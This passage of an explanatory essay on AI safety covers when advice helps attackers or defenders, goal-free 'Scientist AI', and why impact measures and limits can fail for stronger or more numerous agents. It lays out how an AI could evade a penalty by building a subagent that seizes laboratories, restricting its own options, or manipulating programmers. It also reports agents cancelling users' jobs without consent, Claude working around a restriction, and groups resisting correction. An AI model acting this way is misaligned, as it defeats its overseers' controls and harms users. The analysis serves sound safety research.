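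But the AI may be able to publish only the facts that defenders can use. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations. In A and B, only the defender's choice matters, and a defender who knows the situation wins. In C and D, only the attacker's choice matters, and an attacker who knows the situation wins.

| What the AI announces | Defender's average result in A and B | In C and D | Overall |
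|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The situation, always | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The situation, if it is A or B | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The last policy does as much for the defender as private advice would, and it gives the attacker nothing useful.

The joint statement on cryptography followed a similar policy. Defenders can act on the advice to "move to the new standards" and thieves mostly can't, while the methods would mainly help thieves. The separation isn't perfect, because the news that a weakness exists is itself a clue. In the companion paper on unit distances, the mathematician Timothy Gowers imagines giving an expert the shortest set of hints that would lead to the proof. The first hint, "look for a counterexample", takes only one bit to express, but it would have helped him far more than its length suggests, because he had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture.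 A cryptographer who learns that some trusted system has a flaw may likewise search with new confidence.

Silence can also reveal information. In another of the paper's games, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the AI can prove to everyone which it is. An attacker who knows the defender is strong doesn't attack, so whenever the defender is strong, the AI says so. The attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff is −3.5 with the AI and 2 without it. This game is not zero-sum, and the AI does harm only because it can't commit in advance to saying nothing. A company that plans to withhold dangerous answers might therefore need to decide beforehand which topics it will never comment on, even when the news is good.

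### How far these theorems reach

The adviser in Theorem 2's model takes no actions, so the theorem doesn't show that an AI with limits on its own actions must be either useless or dangerous. If an AI quietly repaired the weak software itself, it would help the defender without telling the attacker how. The third condition would no longer hold, and neither would the theorem's conclusion. But that AI would be an agent with access to important computers, so its designers would again have to limit its side effects.

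The zero-sum assumption matters just as much. Mattsson and colleagues chose it to define help and harm precisely, and they don't think most real situations are zero-sum. With a worldwide cancer cure, no opponent loses whenever a patient recovers, so the theorem gives no reason to expect harm if an AI publishes the recipe to everyone. The recipe for the replicator would be dangerous in anyone's hands, so the problem there is bad advice rather than good advice reaching the wrong person.

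So the theorem matters mainly for answers that can help both attackers and defenders, such as those about software flaws or disease. For these, it is strong evidence that careful wording can't fully replace knowing who will read the answer. It doesn't set a value for the penalty strength μ or show that catastrophes and benefits have similar impact scores.

Designers can also give up one of the three conditions. They can screen users before granting access, as AI companies have done with some of their most capable models, or encrypt the advice so that only the defender can read it. They can let the AI ask follow-up questions that a real victim could answer easily, although an attacker can invent a story or behave well until they get the valuable advice. Or they can make the advice deliberately imprecise, which makes it less useful to honest users too. All of these restrict who receives help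 or how much they receive, and they require information about people that a value-neutral impact measure doesn't use.

### A system without goals

The theorems assume an adviser whose goal is to help defenders. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) instead proposes a "Scientist AI" that is meant to understand the world without having any preferences about what happens in it. One part of the system produces theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer.

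Training an AI to answer well could still give it a reason to influence events. If it earned a reward whenever a forecast came true, it might learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. For example, it could predict that a bank will fail and start a panic that makes the bank fail. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the real world. They also suggest restricting the system to counterfactual questions, such as whether the bank would fail if nobody ever read the answer. Any panic the answer caused would then have no bearing on whether the answer was correct.

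For the cancer plans, a system like this would have a clear advantage over an agent because it would have no stake in the plan. Someone who asked "which plan would remove the most tumours?" might get the replicator, because the question leaves out the same things that a badly written goal does. But they could then ask what the microbe will be doing in ten years and expect an honest forecast, whereas an agent that wanted its plan approved might have a reason to mislead them. People would still have to think of the second question, and the forecast would have to be good enough to answer it.

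In discussing objections, Mattsson and colleagues ask why a highly capable system would stay in its role instead of acting directly or changing how people contain it. They also cite an argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating an AI gives little protection if its goals conflict with those of its users. Bengio and colleagues would reply that their system has no such goals. That answers the objection only if the training works as they intend, and nobody has yet shown that it would in a system much more capable than people.

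Having no goals doesn't prevent misuse either. A system without goals has no reason to withhold a method for breaking encryption, so somebody else has to decide which questions it may answer. Mattsson and colleagues add that access to such a system would give people power, and that building one would show others that it was possible.

It would also be easy to turn the system into an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result and repeat. The goal would be in the program instead of the system, but the effect might be much the same. Bengio and colleagues want to use the Scientist AI partly as a guardrail that checks what agents propose to do, which would be a restriction of the kind Overman and Bayati tested, with a better judge. They also want it to help people build even more capable AI more safely. Its advice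 would then be a design for an agent, and people would have to rely on the system's forecasts to judge that design, because no proof checker can confirm that a new agent will behave well.

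## Does a limit hold for more capable or more numerous agents?

Designers can test a restriction only on AIs that already exist, but they then have to rely on it in a more capable AI, or in thousands of AIs working at once. A restriction that blocked catastrophic plans and allowed good ones in the tests may no longer do so in those conditions.

### When the AI's model of the world changes

An AI calculates its impact score by predicting the effects of each action with its own model of the world. Arbital describes how a better model could make the score useless. A weak AI might model the world as a set of objects, only a few of which its actions affect. A stronger AI would work out that every action affects everything at least slightly, so a measure that counts the things a plan affects would give every plan the maximum score.

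Suppose, with invented numbers, that the measure counts how many of 1,000 public statistics a plan changes at all, and μ is 0.001.

| Plan | Task score u | R, weak AI | Total, weak AI | R, strong AI | Total, strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | −1 |
| Small trial | 0.01 | 1 | 0.009 | 1,000 | −0.99 |
| Worldwide cure | 0.9 | 300 | 0.6 | 1,000 | −0.1 |
| Replicator | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

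The weak AI chooses the cure. The strong AI subtracts the same amount from every plan, including doing nothing, because even deciding to do nothing moves electrons in its circuits. It therefore chooses the replicator, and raising μ makes no difference. Arbital warns that this change might come only after the AI has become too intelligent for people to shut down.

An impact measure that counts only the effects an AI can foresee would exclude most butterfly effects, but a more capable AI foresees more of them. *Low impact agency* repeats Armstrong's example, in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and that this will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial compared with that shift.

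A stronger AI may also stop using the concepts its designers used to define the impact measure. If the measure adds up the movements of atoms, and the AI comes to describe the world entirely in terms of quarks, the score could fall to zero for every plan. People's sense of impact can change in a similar way, as when someone loses their religion and stops thinking that private blasphemy matters.

Some formulas fail only when an AI starts to consider very unlikely possibilities. Arbital mentions a proposed penalty whose denominator could approach zero, making the penalty enormous. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the penalty is 10²⁴, the expected penalty is 10¹⁵, and the AI will neglect its task to reduce that chance. The denominator in AUP's formula also approaches zero if the AI will be destroyed unless it acts.

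*Low impact agency* suggests teaching an AI about impact late in its training, from people's ratings, once it has a good model of the world. A separate program could learn the ratings without altering that model. This would help with everything the AI learned before the ratings, but not with what it discovers afterwards. An AI might also adopt false beliefs that make its plans look harmless. *Low impact agency* argues that the incentive to do this is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because an AI that underestimates its impact is free to do more in the real world.

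### The Omni Test

A more capable AI also has more ways to keep its score low. Arbital's examples include editing people's brains so that they don't notice a change, and freezing all the matter in the universe. An AI that had made a hostile AI less likely might build a machine that creates hostile AIs at random, to restore the original risk. Testing a weak AI won't expose these plans, because it can't carry them out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude has already sometimes worked around a simpler restriction instead of stopping.

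Arbital's "Omni Test" is a standard for judging whether an impact measure is safe. Suppose the AI suddenly gained perfect control over every particle in the universe. The measure passes if the AI still couldn't have what people would intuitively call a large influence on the future without getting a high impact score.

Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, which uses billions of variables, fails the test because it has to stop the AI before the AI gains control. Shah's penalty on every action except doing nothing can pass, but it is useless. Arbital adds that a safe measure must not raise so many false alarms that no plan counts as low-impact.

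### Two AIs that each seem to change nothing

One of Armstrong's readers noted that an AI that people would replace if it failed can count its own impact as almost zero. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing a similar problem when two AIs run side by side. Suppose two AIs are working together to release the replicator, and if either stops, the other will finish the job. Everyone dies whether one AI works or both do, so each gives its own choice an impact score near zero. This differs from the asteroid laser, where neither AI could have any effect alone.

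A single AI could create this situation by building a backup during its first task. The backup adds no impact if the two together do only what the AI would have done alone. By the second task there are two AIs, and each regards its own contribution as negligible. Designers could make the AI count the backup's effect on later tasks, but this would give it another reason to manipulate its programmers, this time into giving it tasks with less impact.

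The obvious repair is to compare the real world with one in which both AIs are switched off. This should work for two AIs in the same laboratory. It works less well if AIs run the hospitals and power stations, because switching them all off would be a disaster, and another disaster might look like a small change by comparison. The designers would also have to know about every AI that might take over, including their competitors' AIs.

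### Gaining power through a subagent

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how an AI could get around AUP by building a subagent. AUP's penalty depends on what the AI itself could achieve, so the AI can avoid the penalty by letting the subagent gain power instead.

In the cancer laboratory, the AI's two auxiliary goals are growing bacteria and sequencing tumour DNA, and each has a Q-value of 10. The trick would work like this:

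1. The AI builds a subagent and programs it before giving it any way to move or act.
2. The program tells the subagent to watch the AI. If the AI starts to pursue an auxiliary goal, the subagent helps or hinders it just enough to keep the Q-value at 10. Otherwise, the subagent does whatever cures the most cancer.
3. The Q-value for bacteria assumes that the AI will do its best to grow bacteria, so it stays at 10. The Q-value for DNA stays at 10 for the same reason, and R is zero.
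4. In reality the AI pursues neither auxiliary goal, and the subagent takes over every other laboratory.

This works only if the AI gives up some control. If it could order the subagent to grow bacteria in the captured laboratories, its own Q-value would rise and it would incur a penalty.

Turner's longer comparison, in which the AI stays idle for several steps, closes part of the loophole. The AI really does stay idle after building the subagent, so the subagent can't behave well in the forecast and badly in reality. But the subagent only has to avoid changing what the AI could achieve, and nothing limits what the subagent itself could achieve.

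Designers might want to add the subagent's abilities to the penalty, but they would first have to define a subagent. Armstrong compares a subagent that can only follow a fixed program to a boulder rolling downhill. It makes little sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn south, or what the subagent could achieve if it decided to depart from its program.

Subagents do much less to undermine a penalty on lost abilities. If the AI gives its only robot arm to a subagent, the AI's Q-values fall unless the subagent obeys it, in which case the AI has kept the ability. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so Armstrong finds that subagents don't defeat it as long as the baseline is a world where the AI never acted. If the baseline is inaction from the present step, the AI can build a subagent and then do nothing forever, with no further penalty.

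Relative reachability's survival offers little protection, however. *Low impact agency* points out that a powerful enough AI can do great damage and still be able to reach most of the states it could before.

Subagents are one example of a wider problem. The penalty depends on what the AI could do in future, so the AI can lower it by restricting its own future actions. Before seizing the other laboratories, for instance, it could permanently lock itself out of growing more bacteria or sequencing more DNA than it can now. Seizing them would then leave both Q-values unchanged, and it could still use the laboratories for anything else. It might also persuade people to act on its behalf.

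Armstrong's worked examples are small grid worlds with a single auxiliary goal. With many auxiliary goals, the AI would have to keep many Q-values steady at once, which a weak AI probably couldn't manage. Armstrong expects a very intelligent AI could do it well enough, since it only has to reduce the penalty.

### What the repairs cost

Turner proposed penalising the AI for becoming better able to achieve its own goal, instead of using auxiliary goals. An AI would then gain nothing by making itself unable to achieve that goal. But this version discourages an AI meant to cure cancer from becoming better at it, as it should, for example by building a better microscope. It also does not penalise losses, so it no longer protects a vase or a rare tumour sample.

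Armstrong replied that the AI could still build a subagent if it got the timing right. The AI could program the subagent so that finishing it now is worth the same to the AI as pausing for one step. Comparing the two options would then show no gain in power. Turner thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem has no clean solution, but had not yet thought about it very hard.

A reader of Armstrong's post considered dropping the comparison with doing nothing, so that the AI would be penalized whenever anyone made an auxiliary goal easy to achieve, but saw that this would give the AI a reason to stop people from becoming good at those goals. For example, a medical AI might hold back other researchers.

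Designers could also return to measuring changes in the world, as Armstrong and Levinstein do. Such a measure counts a change whether the AI or a subagent causes it. But it also gives the worldwide cure a high score, which was the main reason to measure power instead. The measures that are hardest to evade through subagents therefore tend to leave the least room for large benefits.

Mild optimisation, which limits how hard an AI searches, may not carry over to the systems the AI builds. Arbital notes that an AI whose goal includes low impact has some reason to build successors that also have low impact. An AI limited only in how hard it searches has no such reason in its goal. For example, a quantiliser might pick the plan "write a program that finds the best cure", which human researchers could easily propose, and the new program might search without any limit.

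### Small effects that add up

Even if every AI stays within its limit, many AIs together can do great harm. Suppose 10,000 farms each have an AI that adds a little antibiotic to the animals' feed. No single farm contributes much to antibiotic resistance, so each AI gives itself a low impact score. Together, they may make the drug useless for everyone.

A limit on the AIs' total impact can prevent them from jointly causing a catastrophe, but it leaves less for each AI. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the worldwide cure had an impact of 60 over a century and the replicator had 1,000, so a budget of 100 let one AI deliver the cure but blocked the replicator. Now suppose there are 17 AIs whose impacts add up, and a total of 1,000 or more is catastrophic. With a budget of 100 each, they could reach 1,700. If they instead share a total budget just below 1,000 equally, each gets less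 than 59, which is slightly too little for the cure.

The AIs could instead draw on a common pool, with one getting 60 for the cure and the others sharing the rest. Somebody would then have to decide which plans deserve the most, or the AIs would have to agree among themselves.

### How agents share a budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well AI agents share limited resources. It compared a single agent serving every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The agents had no impact limit and nothing catastrophic could happen, so the results are about coordination.

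The experiment used four settings. In one, researchers' agents shared an overnight allowance of AI computation that was too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers' agents shared one or two machines for testing code before a release. Patients' agents competed for appointments at a fully booked clinic, and personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other:

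| Setting | What the score measures | Separate agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing allowance | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Code release | Value of released code, compared with the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |
| Personal assistants | How often the group honoured one user's special request | About half as often as the single agent | – |

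Larger teams often failed because most agents did nothing. With the computing allowance, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a team can score well overall while treating individual users badly.

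Paliskara and colleagues found remedies, but each worked only in some settings. A team leader told to rank jobs by value helped with the computing allowance, and teams of four and eight with such a leader did better than the single agent. Letting only a leader place the order didn't help the personal assistants. A check that stopped an agent from ordering until it had read its messages worked much better. With the check, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again. A shared impact budget would probably also need a leader or an enforced procedure, and agents that belong to rival companies may have neither.

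Designers also cannot predict how a group will behave from the average behaviour of its members. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. Agents using a model called Sol chose option A about equally often whether everyone in a group received the same number in their instructions (160 of 216 choices) or each received a different one (158). But groups whose members received different numbers completed 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 5.12 when members received the same number. Identical agents with identical information tend to make the same choice at the same time, which could also make them use up a shared budget all at once.

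Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that agents with safety training can still act in misaligned ways as a team. Anderson (2026) writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents may resist correction even if each member would accept it.

### Testing whether a limit keeps its meaning

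Designers could have increasingly capable models score a few hundred plans whose consequences people already understand. Catastrophes should continue to score many times higher than good plans. Suppose a stronger model finds another 10,000 units of impact in every plan, so that the cure scores 10,060 and the replicator 11,000. The replicator still scores higher, but the ratio between them falls from about 17 to 1.09, which is too small for Turner's method of gradually lowering μ.

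Other tests could give the AI new abilities, such as building subagents or restricting its own future actions, while another AI searches for disastrous plans with low scores. Designers could approximate the Omni Test by giving an AI complete control of a simulated world. *Low impact agency* recommends toy worlds in which the AI starts with an imperfect model and improves it by learning, so that researchers can see whether the measure breaks when the model changes. To test whether effects accumulate, researchers could run 1, 100 and 10,000 agents and compare each result with a run with no agents, instead of adding up the scores the agents give themselves.

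Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether it will remain safe. Checking what an agent does over a fixed number of steps is feasible but would miss any later harm.
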